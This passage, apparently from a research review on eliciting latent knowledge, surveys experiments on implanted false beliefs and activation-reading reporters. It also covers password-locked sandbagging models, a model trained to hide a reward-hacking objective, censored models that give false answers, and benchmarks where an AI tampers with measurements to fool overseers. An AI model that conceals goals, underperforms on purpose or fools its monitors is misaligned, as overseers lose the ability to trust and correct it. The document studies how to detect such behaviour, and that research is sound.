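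Facts taught by SDF withstood challenges better than facts given in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models with SDF usually kept it and sometimes argued for it against the opposing model. Longer reasoning also made little difference in tests on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, with up to about 1,200 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning. Beyond that length, the model mostly repeated itself.

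Plausibility made the biggest difference to which facts passed:

| Class of false fact | Example | Belief under pressure | Can an adversarial probe tell it from true facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually holds | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually holds | In two cases out of five |
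| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually holds | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Yes |

The last column comes from the stricter of two tests on activations. In the easier one, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe classified most of them as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But it gave similar results for facts that were only in the prompt, which the model often dropped when challenged. A standard truth probe's result is therefore poor evidence that an implanted fact has become the model's best guess.

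The stricter test used 60 facts: 20 false and 20 true ones implanted in a smaller Llama model, and 20 that were not implanted. A probe was fitted to find a single direction in the activations that separates true from false across 59 of the facts, then tested on the one left out. The implanted true facts keep the probe from succeeding just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

The probe caught most of the false implanted facts, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. Synthetic documents contain more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference. An activation-reading reporter could similarly do well on implanted facts by detecting traces of how they were made.

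The gravity model shows why an experimenter may have to throw out some facts. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In that case, the experimenter has no single best guess to compare a reporter's answer with, because any answer will match some of the model's other outputs.

More plausible facts avoid this problem, but a labeler might guess them too. Slocum and colleagues' false claims about recent events were mostly denials of surprising events that had happened. The original model already tended to agree with these claims before they were implanted. If a labeler would too, the question is not decisive, however deeply the model believes the fact. Arbitrary details, such as which port a fictional ship uses, avoid both problems because the model has no earlier belief to overcome and the labeler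 has no good way to guess.

### Implanting thousands of facts in one model

A precise score needs hundreds of decisive items, which takes a lot of compute if every fact needs its own fine-tuning run. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever fact appears in a tagged slot in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote 200 to 500 documents for each. Each training example had a fact in the slot, followed by a document written for that fact. They then filled the slot with facts the model had never trained on and used the model as an ordinary chat model.

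A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B model met this standard 9% of the time. It often accepted the fact but almost always cited the prompt. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%, although the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. Ordinary SDF still produced firmer beliefs, both when questions assumed the true fact and when a user pushed back.

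Events after the end of the training data had been the easiest to implant deeply with SDF, but here they were among the hardest. The model had no knowledge of its own about them, so it tended to accept the prompt's claims.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate further, but it also optimized the model directly for their main measure of belief. They say that behaviour can't prove belief, especially after such training, so they also converted the model's intermediate activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". The original model produced many of these when it processed a false fact, while the trained model produced hardly any. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't just pretending to believe the fact, though a model could represent a pretence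 without using those words.

For a test of reporters, the main drawback is that the fact is in the prompt. Experimenters can hide it from the labeler, but the reporter may just repeat the prompt. Ordinary SDF avoids this problem, but Sutradhar and Roger found that it weakens a model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral or river. When a reporter confirms an implanted fact, the underlying model may be one that accepts almost any invented fact, so the test should include invented facts that nobody implanted.

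### Reporters that read activations

A reporter can also be a second language model that takes in the first one's activations and answers questions about them. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained an early version in *LatentQA*. They gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary question, and recorded its activations. They then trained a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as what the first model's goal was. They often left out the activations recorded on the instruction, so that the copy couldn't simply repeat the instruction.

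In the test on hidden system prompts, the reporter received only activations from the user's message, yet it did 10.8 percentage points better than GPT-4, which could read both the message and the reply. In one example, the hidden prompt tells the model to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the reply mentions a codebreaker. The reporter names information theory as the speaker's most famous discovery, although the mention of a codebreaker might make a reader think of Alan Turing.

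The information in that test was in the prompt, so the reporter may only have recovered hidden text. Facts put into a model's weights by fine-tuning are a harder test. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained reporters on a much broader mix of about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about system prompts, answering yes/no questions about a text (is this statement true?) and predicting the words before or after a stretch of activations. All the training activations came from the original models. The researchers then applied the reporters to fine-tuned copies of those models without training the reporters further.

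The researchers tested the reporter on the secret-keeping models, using prompts that the models answer without revealing their secrets. The reporter scored 59% on the encoded instructions, against 52% for the best earlier white-box method, and 21% on Taboo, against 4%. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three families. For each family, the researchers wrote two versions of the question and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts, so someone using the method on an unknown secret would have a little less help choosing the question.

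Their other test used 100 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, sport, drink, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned models on 500 invented biographies and interviews per person. The fine-tuned model then read only a sentence giving the person's name, and the reporter had to answer questions such as what food the person likes best. The reporter was right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

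It is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the reporter, because the open-weight models themselves answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy but fell to nearly chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. Such a model has learned to complete a sentence about Maria Silva's favourite food but may not have the fact in a form it can use to answer other questions. In a related dataset, even supervised probes scored only 25%.

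A low score doesn't show human simulation either, unless the wrong answers tend to match what a person who saw only the name would guess (for example, that Maria Silva is Brazilian and likes football). Karvonen and colleagues note a simpler reason for wrong answers. They never trained the reporter to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little information.

### Lies that the experimenter did not implant

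If implanted facts behave like ordinary knowledge, methods that recover them should also work on models that conceal ordinary knowledge. Wang and colleagues included both kinds of model in their suite of dishonest models. Two of its five settings use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. One uses the MASK scenarios, and the other asks multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly unless the prompt suggests that the user wants to cause harm. The other three use models with extra fine-tuning. One follows encoded instructions and denies it, one does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password, and one has a hidden objective.

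Anthropic researchers first trained the hidden-objective model on synthetic documents about 52 fictional biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Wang and colleagues allowed no training labels that required understanding the test settings, much as the labelers in a reporter experiment supply no answers about the gap. They did train on honest answers about unrelated matters, which raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65%. Three of the models had been fine-tuned to lie, and any further training might have undone that. To check for this, the researchers also trained on unrelated code, instructions and web text, and this raised honesty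 clearly less.

The best combination reached roughly 80% or more in both settings with the released model, and also with the encoded instructions. It did much worse with the password model and worst with the hidden objective, the two settings where it is least clear what the model knows. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives the right answers in a neutral context, and a model that obeys an encoded instruction must have decoded it. But the password model does badly on mathematics in every normal conversation, so it might believe its wrong answers, or have different beliefs in different contexts. When Wang and colleagues showed it its own solutions and asked whether they contained false statements, it separated correct solutions from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.87. When they had it write the user's next message, the imagined user disputed 77% of the wrong solutions but also 40% of the correct ones.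 For the hidden objective, they were unsure how much the model knows about its own goals.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) moves further from implanted secrets by studying open-weight models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse to answer questions or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge. Because they learned it in ordinary training, the worry about how implanted facts are stored does not apply.

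The researchers selected 90 test questions that one of the models, Qwen3-32B, often got wrong. To build the answer key, they sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and broke the answers into separate facts. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and had another model check them, which left more than 1,500. They then counted how many of these facts each censored model stated over ten attempts at each question.

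A smaller Qwen3 model stated 26% of the facts with no intervention and 73% after fine-tuning on general honesty. None of the fine-tuning data concerned the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the additional facts. But the answer key lists what a different model knows, so the Qwen model may never have learned some of the missing 27%, and may still be suppressing others. An experimenter who implants the facts has a much better idea of which ones the model knows.

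Not every class of technique that worked on implanted secrets worked here, and one that had failed on them did well:

| Class of technique | Implanted secrets | Censored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the model's reply for it | Above 90% for encoded instructions and gender | Brought out notably more facts |
| Have the model write the user's message | Also highly successful on both | Made answers less honest than with no intervention |
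| Fill the prompt with example exchanges | Little effect | Among the strongest |
| Read the activations with sparse autoencoders, which split them into simpler features | Helped the auditor | No clear benefit |

The comparison has several confounders. A secret word or a user's gender is much less information to extract than a full account of a historical event, and the two projects used different models. The example exchanges showed other assistants giving away secrets in one project and true answers to general questions in the other. Still, an experimenter who had ranked these techniques on implanted secrets alone would have picked one that works badly on the censored models.

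The suppression may be easy to disrupt. Casademunt and colleagues found that the answers became more honest after fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset, and even when the prompt included random chat. They suggest that some techniques work by weakening the model's ability to censor rather than by making it honest. The two strongest techniques that need only text also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

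The censored models make up specific false claims to suit new questions, much as if they were predicting what an official reader would approve. In this respect they are closer to human simulators than a model trained to say "I have no secret" is, since that model needs only one answer.

But a full human simulator would give that reader's opinion on every question, including whether an answer is accurate, and these models did not. When shown their own answers as if another model had written them, they picked out the false ones nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking for a confession in the same conversation worked less well, and the smaller Qwen3 model confessed more often to truthful answers than to false ones. So the false answers seem to depend on whether the model is speaking as itself, in both the implanted and natural cases. Wang and colleagues note that they trained their models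 to lie but not to defend the lies when grading them. If labelers who believed the false answers had also supplied the grades in training, a model might well have learned to repeat their mistakes both when answering and when grading.

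## Simulated worlds with a hidden state

An experimenter can write a program that generates a small world and train a model to predict what happens in it, rather than implanting facts one at a time. The program records the full state of the world, such as where each object is, and that record is the answer key. The labeler sees only the readings from a few sensors. If someone in the world interferes with the sensors, the labeler draws the wrong conclusion, while a model that has tracked the events may still represent the true state.

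The gap can come from what the model observes or from what it understands. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its laser-scanner readings to an AI and to a human. The human can't make sense of the readings, so only the AI can judge the shape and distance of nearby objects. A simulated world can create either kind of gap, but in a board game everyone sees the whole position, so the gap has to come from understanding.

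### A vault with two cameras

In one example, two cameras in a vault point at a pedestal that may or may not hold a diamond. Someone can block either camera with a screen painted to look like the pedestal with the diamond on it. The model reads a log of everything people did in the room. The labeler sees only the two images and concludes that the diamond is there if both show it.

| Diamond | Screen in front of | Diamond visible on cameras 1, 2 | Labeler concludes | Decisive? | In training if the labeler errs only at test? | In training if the labeler errs in training too? |
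|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | Neither | Yes, yes | There | No | Yes | Yes |
| There | Camera 1 | Yes, yes | There | No | Yes | Yes |
| There | Camera 2 | Yes, yes | There | No | Yes | Yes |
| There | Both | Yes, yes | There | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Neither | No, no | Gone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Camera 1 | Yes, no | Gone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Camera 2 | No, yes | Gone | No | Yes | Yes |
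| Gone | Both | Yes, yes | There | Yes | No | Yes |

If the model works out from the log where the diamond is, only one of the eight states is decisive. A less careful labeler, who is satisfied when either camera shows the diamond, would also be wrong when the diamond is gone and only one screen is up, which makes three decisive states.

To make the labeler err only at test, the experimenter excludes thefts behind two screens from training and may use any of the other seven states. But if none of the training states has a screen, a reporter that copies camera 1 fits every label, as do the direct translator and the human simulator. Adding states in which the cameras disagree rules out the reporter that copies camera 1.

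If the labeler errs in training too, the model also trains on thefts behind two screens with the label "there", which favours the human simulator. The experimenter can set how many of these examples the program produces, which is hard to do with human labelers.

A good test needs more than the decisive state. A reporter that has only learned to answer "gone" whenever it reads about two screens gets that state right, but it gets the answer wrong when the diamond is safe behind both screens. The experimenter should therefore also include the safe state, even though the model and the labeler agree on it.

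### The measurement tampering benchmark

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the first worked-out version of this design. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets. The one closest to the vault story consists of short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, which is a list containing a diamond object, and then runs some code from a "protector" and some from a "robber". The diamond is safe if the list still contains a diamond object at the end.

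A measurement is a yes/no check that normally shows whether the outcome occurred. The vault has three, which check whether its shiniest object is as shiny as a diamond, whether its hardest object is as hard as one, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. Tampering makes the measurements positive even though the diamond is gone. In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, fixes the shine reading at the diamond's value, and makes the vault print "Diamond" whatever it contains. The robber then takes the diamond. Roger and colleagues call such a case a fake positive. In a real positive, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

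| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Where the truth comes from | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Running the program | Code built only from 29 simple templates |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | GPT-4's judgement | Stories in very simple English |
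| Text properties | A text and a list of edits, each with a condition | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | GPT-4's judgement of whether the last condition holds | No edits that imitate the ones the last condition triggers |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, its tests and a solution | Whether each test passes | Known solutions and deliberately faulty ones | Functions of four lines or fewer |

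Only the diamond dataset is a fully simulated world. For the stories and the edited texts, GPT-4 supplies both the measurements and the ground-truth labels, so those labels are another language model's judgments.

On trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. These examples represent an early stage of training, when an AI still imitates people and its overseers understand what it does. Untrusted examples represent a later stage, when the AI has found its own strategies. Their measurements may be wrong, and nobody marks which ones are. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements, and 15% have conflicting measurements.

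Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUROC for distinguishing real positives from fake ones. A perfect human simulator gets 0.5 because the measurements look the same in both groups. A reporter that tracks the diamond perfectly gets 1. A model that is merely less confident when the code is odd can score in between.

A high score doesn't prove that a detector tracks the diamond. Roger and colleagues excluded test cases where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. In the two-camera vault, these are all the states with the diamond present and a screen up. This was reasonable for their purpose, since a developer who wants to stop rewarding tampering can use a tampering detector just as well as a diamond detector. But the exclusion removes the cases that would distinguish a direct translator from a reporter that only notices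 interference. An experimenter who uses the benchmark to test reporters should restore those cases.

### Detection methods and their scores

Most of the methods start from a model fine-tuned to predict the measurements on all the examples, including those with tampering. On the diamond dataset, the model predicts them well, with an AUROC of 0.93 or higher, so it has had the chance to learn when the labeler will be fooled. The experimenter then trains a reporter on top of this model without teaching it to call a fake positive real. This setup solves the problem that a reporter may otherwise have no way to predict the mistakes of a labeler that errs only at test.

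| Method | How it works | AUROC on the diamond dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Train a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | Train a probe to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that fake ones look stranger | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrain the model to predict whether all measurements are positive, leaving out the untrusted examples where they are | 0.89 |

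Another method removes the direction in the activations that separates positive from negative measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. Since the probe can't use the measurements, it may learn to detect the diamond instead. This method did better than the other probes when fake positives were common relative to real ones, but a developer wouldn't know that proportion in advance.

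The ceiling is a probe trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues write in one place that four methods came close to it on the diamond dataset and in another that none did, so the result there is unclear. On the generated stories, the ceiling was nearly perfect, and the best method, probing for evidence of tampering, stayed far below it. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well under 0.5, which means they ranked fake positives above real ones. Neither a direct translator nor a human simulator would do that, so those probes had picked up some other feature. On text properties, the best method beat the simple baselines but did not approach the ceiling, and on function correctness the baselines did best. A companion post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, concludes that no current technique comes close to reliably matching training on true labels.

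A simplified version of exclusion fine-tuning, without the continued training on individual measurements, scored 0.90, about the same as the full method. The full method's good score may therefore not support the rationale for that training, which is that it will keep the useful parts of the model's computation while the link from tampering to the final answer decays.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a reporter in a simulated world with a hidden state. *MechELK* (2026) looks for latent knowledge in the activations of three open-weight models, using 817 trivia-style questions that tempt models into common falsehoods, 1,200 factual questions for models fine-tuned to answer wrongly, and 400 scenarios about deception. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather reporter that must infer sunshine from other measurements, but they use it to explain their definitions. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned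 Training* conditions a model on different levels of oversight during training, in the hope of drawing on its knowledge of an ideal evaluator at deployment. This would be easy to try in a simulated vault, where the number of cameras could set the level of oversight. The program's record of the hidden state would show whether the model's answers go beyond what the best-equipped labeler in training could see.

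### Why tampering may leave traces

Roger and colleagues argue in an appendix that detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting a model's knowledge in general, though they call the argument speculative. The argument requires measurements with several parts, but one video camera can be enough because its footage contains many details that must be consistent with each other.

Part of the argument is that failed tampering leaves evidence. If a thief covers only one of two cameras, the images conflict, whereas a plan that fails without tampering usually makes all the measurements negative. Conflicting measurements therefore provide labeled examples of tampering, and a probe trained on them might also detect successful tampering.

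The number of such examples depends on the thief's skill. Suppose a thief who has taken the diamond gets each screen into place with probability p, independently of the other. The thief then fools both cameras with probability p², and the cameras disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

| p | Both cameras fooled | Cameras disagree | Disagreements per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 200 |
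| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2% | 2 |

So the evidence becomes scarce as the thief improves. Roger and colleagues expect the same of an AI that developers reward for good measurements. They suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, which should be possible even where people couldn't fool every sensor at once. Alternatively, they suggest fine-tuning a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for conflicting measurements. Neither approach helps if a single action fools both cameras, because then there are no partial failures.

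The argument also depends on why the measurements agree. When nobody tampers, both cameras show the diamond because it is there. When someone covers both cameras, they agree for a different reason, and a model that predicts the images may reach its prediction by a different computation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal explanation for why the predicted images look as if the diamond is safe, then testing whether that explanation still applies to a new case.

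Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot, Rob, which understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. Rob tries to deduce what camera 2 will show from the computation behind the prediction for camera 1. If the diamond is there, Rob recognizes the step that computes its presence and expects camera 2 to show it too. If a screen is responsible for the image, the computation is unfamiliar and Rob can't tell what camera 2 will show. This works only if the predictor computes once whether the diamond is there, uses the result for both cameras, and does so in the same way on untrusted examples as on trusted ones.

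The results fit the argument only loosely. The two datasets without traces of failed tampering are text properties and function correctness. In both, measurements often conflict for reasons other than tampering (an ordinary bug makes only some tests fail, for example). The methods had little success on function correctness, but the measurements there were also much harder to predict, so the missing traces may not be the cause.

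Probing for evidence failed in a variant of the stories, where Roger and colleagues added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe had probably learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence, rather than whether there had been tampering. In the two-camera vault, such a probe would react to disagreement between the cameras but miss a theft behind two screens, as would a human simulator. When the researchers instead trained an entire new copy of the model to predict the evidence, without first training it to predict measurements, some versions scored 0.90 to 0.95. They suspect that the measurement training had made the model focus on what the auditor would find.

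Outside interference is another difficulty, because an AI that protects the cameras from a burglar may produce much the same signs of attempted tampering as one that covers them itself.

Greenblatt (2023), in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, compares the problem with learning from a weaker model's labels. A weak labeler makes ordinary mistakes of all kinds, but in tampering detection the measurements are sufficient unless someone tampers with them, so a method needs to catch only one kind of error. Greenblatt concedes that no definition of tampering is precise enough to settle whether a given dataset has the right structure. A commenter on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* doubts that people can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they will want AI to do. If that's right, a method's success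 in a vault with good sensors is weak evidence that it would work on those tasks.

### Training from scratch or starting from a language model

An experimenter can train a model from scratch using only data from the simulated world, or describe the world to a model already trained on human text.

Training a model from scratch gives much better control over what it learns. Its training data contains no text about thieves covering cameras and no examples of honest answers about vaults. But the model also starts with no concept of an honest answer. It has to learn what "is the diamond there?" means from the labeler's answers, which fit "do both cameras show the diamond?" equally well. A model trained only to predict the images already computes the answer to the camera question, so a human simulator is easy to learn. Finding one might therefore tell us little about models that have already learned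 what people mean by "there".

A pretrained language model has the opposite problem, because it may have learned the right answer from people. Its training data includes many stories in which someone fools a camera, and in most of them the narrator eventually says what really happened. Roger and colleagues note that prompting a large chat model would solve at least some of their datasets, but they decided against it because they don't expect prompting to work reliably where a model understands more than people can. No text pairs a question about the diamond with an answer that took superhuman understanding, so the model may well report what people would think.

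They fine-tuned smaller pretrained models instead, starting at 350 million parameters for the diamond dataset, and trained none from scratch. In one experiment, they replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and many common words in the code, with random letters. The model predicted the measurements almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.94 instead of 0.96, and the detection scores stayed similar. The model apparently relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than on what it had learned about Python in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the diamond dataset is therefore closer to training from scratch than it looks, and the results are weaker evidence about models that draw on human concepts.

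Greenblatt expects "what humans think" to be more prominent than the truth both in models trained on human text and in models trained to predict measurements that are often tampered with. If so, neither choice avoids the human simulator, but its source differs between them, so an experimenter could test the same vault with both kinds of model. *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (2022) has a ready method for doing this in text games. The game program gives the full state after every action, and the researchers turned it into ordinary sentences to make use of what a pretrained model has already learned. They also distinguished the full state from the facts known from the preceding text. The facts in the full state that aren't known from the text are well suited to creating a knowledge gap.

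### Whether the model represents the program's variable

The program's record shows where the diamond is, but not whether the model has worked this out. In the two-camera vault, the decisive state is the one with both screens up, when the cameras show a diamond whether or not it is there. A model trained only to predict those images can stop tracking the diamond once it reads that the second screen is up. The experimenter would then count a wrong answer of "there" as dishonest, even though the model had not worked out where the diamond was. One remedy is to let the screens fall at random later and train the model to predict the later images too, so that remembering the diamond's location improves its predictions.

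Roger and colleagues think a model probably has to track the contents of the vault to predict what a program prints, but say that no simple test can confirm this. For function correctness, they say the model might instead check only whether the lines that a test runs contain an error, without assessing whether the whole function is correct.

If a probe trained on the true labels succeeds, it shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model treats it as an answer to the question people are asking. On the diamond dataset, such probes did much worse on small models that had seen little code, even though a model with only 70 million parameters predicted the measurements with an AUROC of 0.87. Predicting the sensors well therefore doesn't guarantee that the truth is easy to read from the activations.

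Results also may not carry over to concepts that nobody coded. Here, "the diamond is safe" means that a list contains an object of a certain class, which is always either true or false. People want to ask AI systems whether a plan is safe or research is sound, and no program could record the answer. Roger and colleagues limit their claims to concrete, short-term outcomes that are clear to people. They say their approach might not cover alignment research, for example, because people may be unable to judge the intermediate results.

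The worlds are also narrow. People wrote all 76 of the harder templates in the diamond dataset, and a method may exploit regularities in them that real tampering lacks. The detectors did about as well on templates they had not seen in training, but the same people wrote those. No AI in these experiments had a reason to tamper or avoid detection. Roger and colleagues propose training an AI that has such a reason. This would also provide better evidence of knowledge, because a model that can carry out the tampering must understand at least some of what it is doing.

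## Labelers that are wrong by a rule

The labeler in the two-camera vault is wrong only because of what the screens hide. An experimenter can also start from ordinary questions with known answers and write a rule that gets some of them wrong. The rule gives the labeler's answer to any test question, so the experimenter can identify the decisive items in advance and produce thousands of them. With human labelers, someone has to collect the answers one at a time, and the same person may answer the same question differently a week later.

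A rule's mistakes are also learnable in the sense of Theorem 5.1, so a human simulator has something to copy.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" language models are the best-known example. They make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Of their 12 datasets, five are arithmetic (addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring, and modular addition). The others cover capital cities, the hemisphere a city lies in, city populations, authors, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

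The table shows examples of Bob's rule for addition, which accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For comparison, it also shows an invented rule for capitals, in which the labeler assumes each country's largest city is its capital.

| Statement | Truth | Rule's answer | Decisive if the model knows the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 36 = 83 | True | False | Yes |
| 47 + 36 = 93 | False | True | Yes |
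| 47 + 36 = 85 | False | False | No |
| Ankara is the capital of Turkey | True | False | Yes |
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey | False | True | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of France | True | True | No |

People often mistake Istanbul for Turkey's capital, so a language model could probably predict that error without training on the rule, but it could not predict Bob's wrong sums that way. The rule for capitals is therefore the better choice if the labeler should be wrong only at test time.

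Mallen and colleagues deal with Bob's strangeness by first fine-tuning the model on his answers. They then train the reporter, a probe, on prompts that name Alice, whose answers are correct. When the prompt names Bob, a probe that has learned to track the truth acts as a direct translator, and one that has learned to track the named person's answer acts as a human simulator. Because the model was trained to answer as both characters, its activations may contain both kinds of information. The secret-keeping models mostly withhold information, whereas a quirky model gives a specific wrong answer that the experimenter can compute.

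### How much of the truth the probes recover

The scores are AUROCs, which measure how often the probe scores a true statement above a false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a probe that follows Bob perfectly on decisive items gets 0.

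Mallen and colleagues report how much of the performance gap a probe recovers, where 0% matches the model's own answers to Bob's prompts and 100% matches its answers to Alice's. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. It uses a simple classifier to compare the model's activations for the same question with each of the two possible answers attached. Probes worked best in the middle layers, where they usually reported what the model knew regardless of what it went on to answer.

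When the test questions were harder than the ones used to train the probe, the figure fell to 75%. As in the vault, the training labels cover only easy cases. This split also rules out some probes that would otherwise pass. A probe might do well on easy questions by detecting how familiar a statement looks, because simple truths are much more common than simple falsehoods in a model's training data. Familiarity is much less useful on hard questions.

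Splitting questions by difficulty can also change the proportion of true statements. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) reused these datasets, training on the easiest quarter of the questions and testing on the hardest quarter. In the science questions, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. A method can fail on the hard questions because the mix of answers has reversed, even if it has learned nothing about what Bob would say.

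Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's influence without trying to determine the true answer. Their detector looks for mechanistic anomalies, which are signs that the model is reaching its answer in an unusual way. Its AUROC was 0.95, meaning that a random untruthful case had a 95% chance of looking more anomalous than a random truthful one.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, describe how such a detector works. They collect the outputs of the probes at every layer into one list of numbers, x, for each question. From the easy questions with Alice, they compute the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance:

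d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is a distance from the average that gives more weight to deviations in directions where the normal cases hardly vary. The detector has no exposure to Bob before the test.

### The same test in a recurrent network

Paulo and colleagues tested whether these results depend on the transformer, the design behind most language models. They repeated the experiment on 11 of the datasets with Mamba, a recurrent network that compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state, and with a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

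The best probe in both models was the simplest supervised one, which takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Trained on easy questions with Alice and tested on hard ones with Bob, it averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer. The detectors did slightly better in the transformer, where the best average was 0.85, against 0.82 in Mamba. One apparent difference between the models is probably a misprint. In the summary, logistic regression on contrast pairs scores only 0.52 in the transformer, but its scores on the separate datasets average 0.71.

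Those separate scores are more informative than the averages. The next table gives several of the Mamba results on hard questions, with the share of the gap each implies.

| Dataset | Model's answers with Bob | Model's answers with Alice | Probe with Bob | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 92% |
| Addition | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 84% |
| Hemisphere | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 81% |
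| Subtraction | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 67% |
| Multiplication | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 271% |
| Squaring | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.52 | −9% |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | No gap |

The probe succeeds most clearly on authors and addition, where the model's answers with Bob rank falsehoods above truths and the probe almost completely reverses that ranking. On multiplication, the probe does much better than the model's answers even with Alice, so those answers were a poor measure of the model's knowledge. On squaring, the probe is at chance although the model has some knowledge of the answers.

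On the capitals dataset, the model answered as truthfully with Bob as with Alice, so a high probe score there is not evidence that the probe tracks the truth when the model repeats Bob's errors. The same holds for the dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. Averaging over all the datasets mixes these cases with the real tests, so an experimenter should first check that each model has learned the rule.

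Johnston and colleagues checked this by asking each question once with each kind of name and measuring how far the model's answers moved towards that character's labels. With some datasets, the models began to overfit before they had learned to treat the characters differently. This happened with the "authors" dataset on both models they used, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### A name that works as a switch

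The main objection to the design is that a name indicates exactly when the model should be wrong. Real labelers don't mark their mistakes. For example, a reviewer's signature is the same whether they caught a bug or missed it.

The objection is serious for the anomaly detector. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* acknowledges that a detector could get a perfect score just by spotting "Alice" or "Bob" in the prompt. It could do this without any earlier examples of "Bob" prompts, since a prompt without "Alice" is already unusual.

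On modular addition, for example, Paulo and colleagues' transformer did barely better than chance, and about equally well with either character (0.58 with Bob, 0.59 with Alice). Yet one detector distinguished the two characters with an AUROC of 0.999. The transformer can hardly have used much knowledge with Alice that it didn't use with Bob. The detector was more likely responding to the name, or to a difference in processing that had little effect on the answers.

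To make the task harder, Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 that mark a truthful character and 16 that mark an erring one. They trained the detector on prompts with four of the truthful names and tested it on twelve other names of each kind. In a comparison on Mistral, detection improved only on modular addition and got much worse on many of the other datasets. This supports the suspicion that detectors had been relying on the names.

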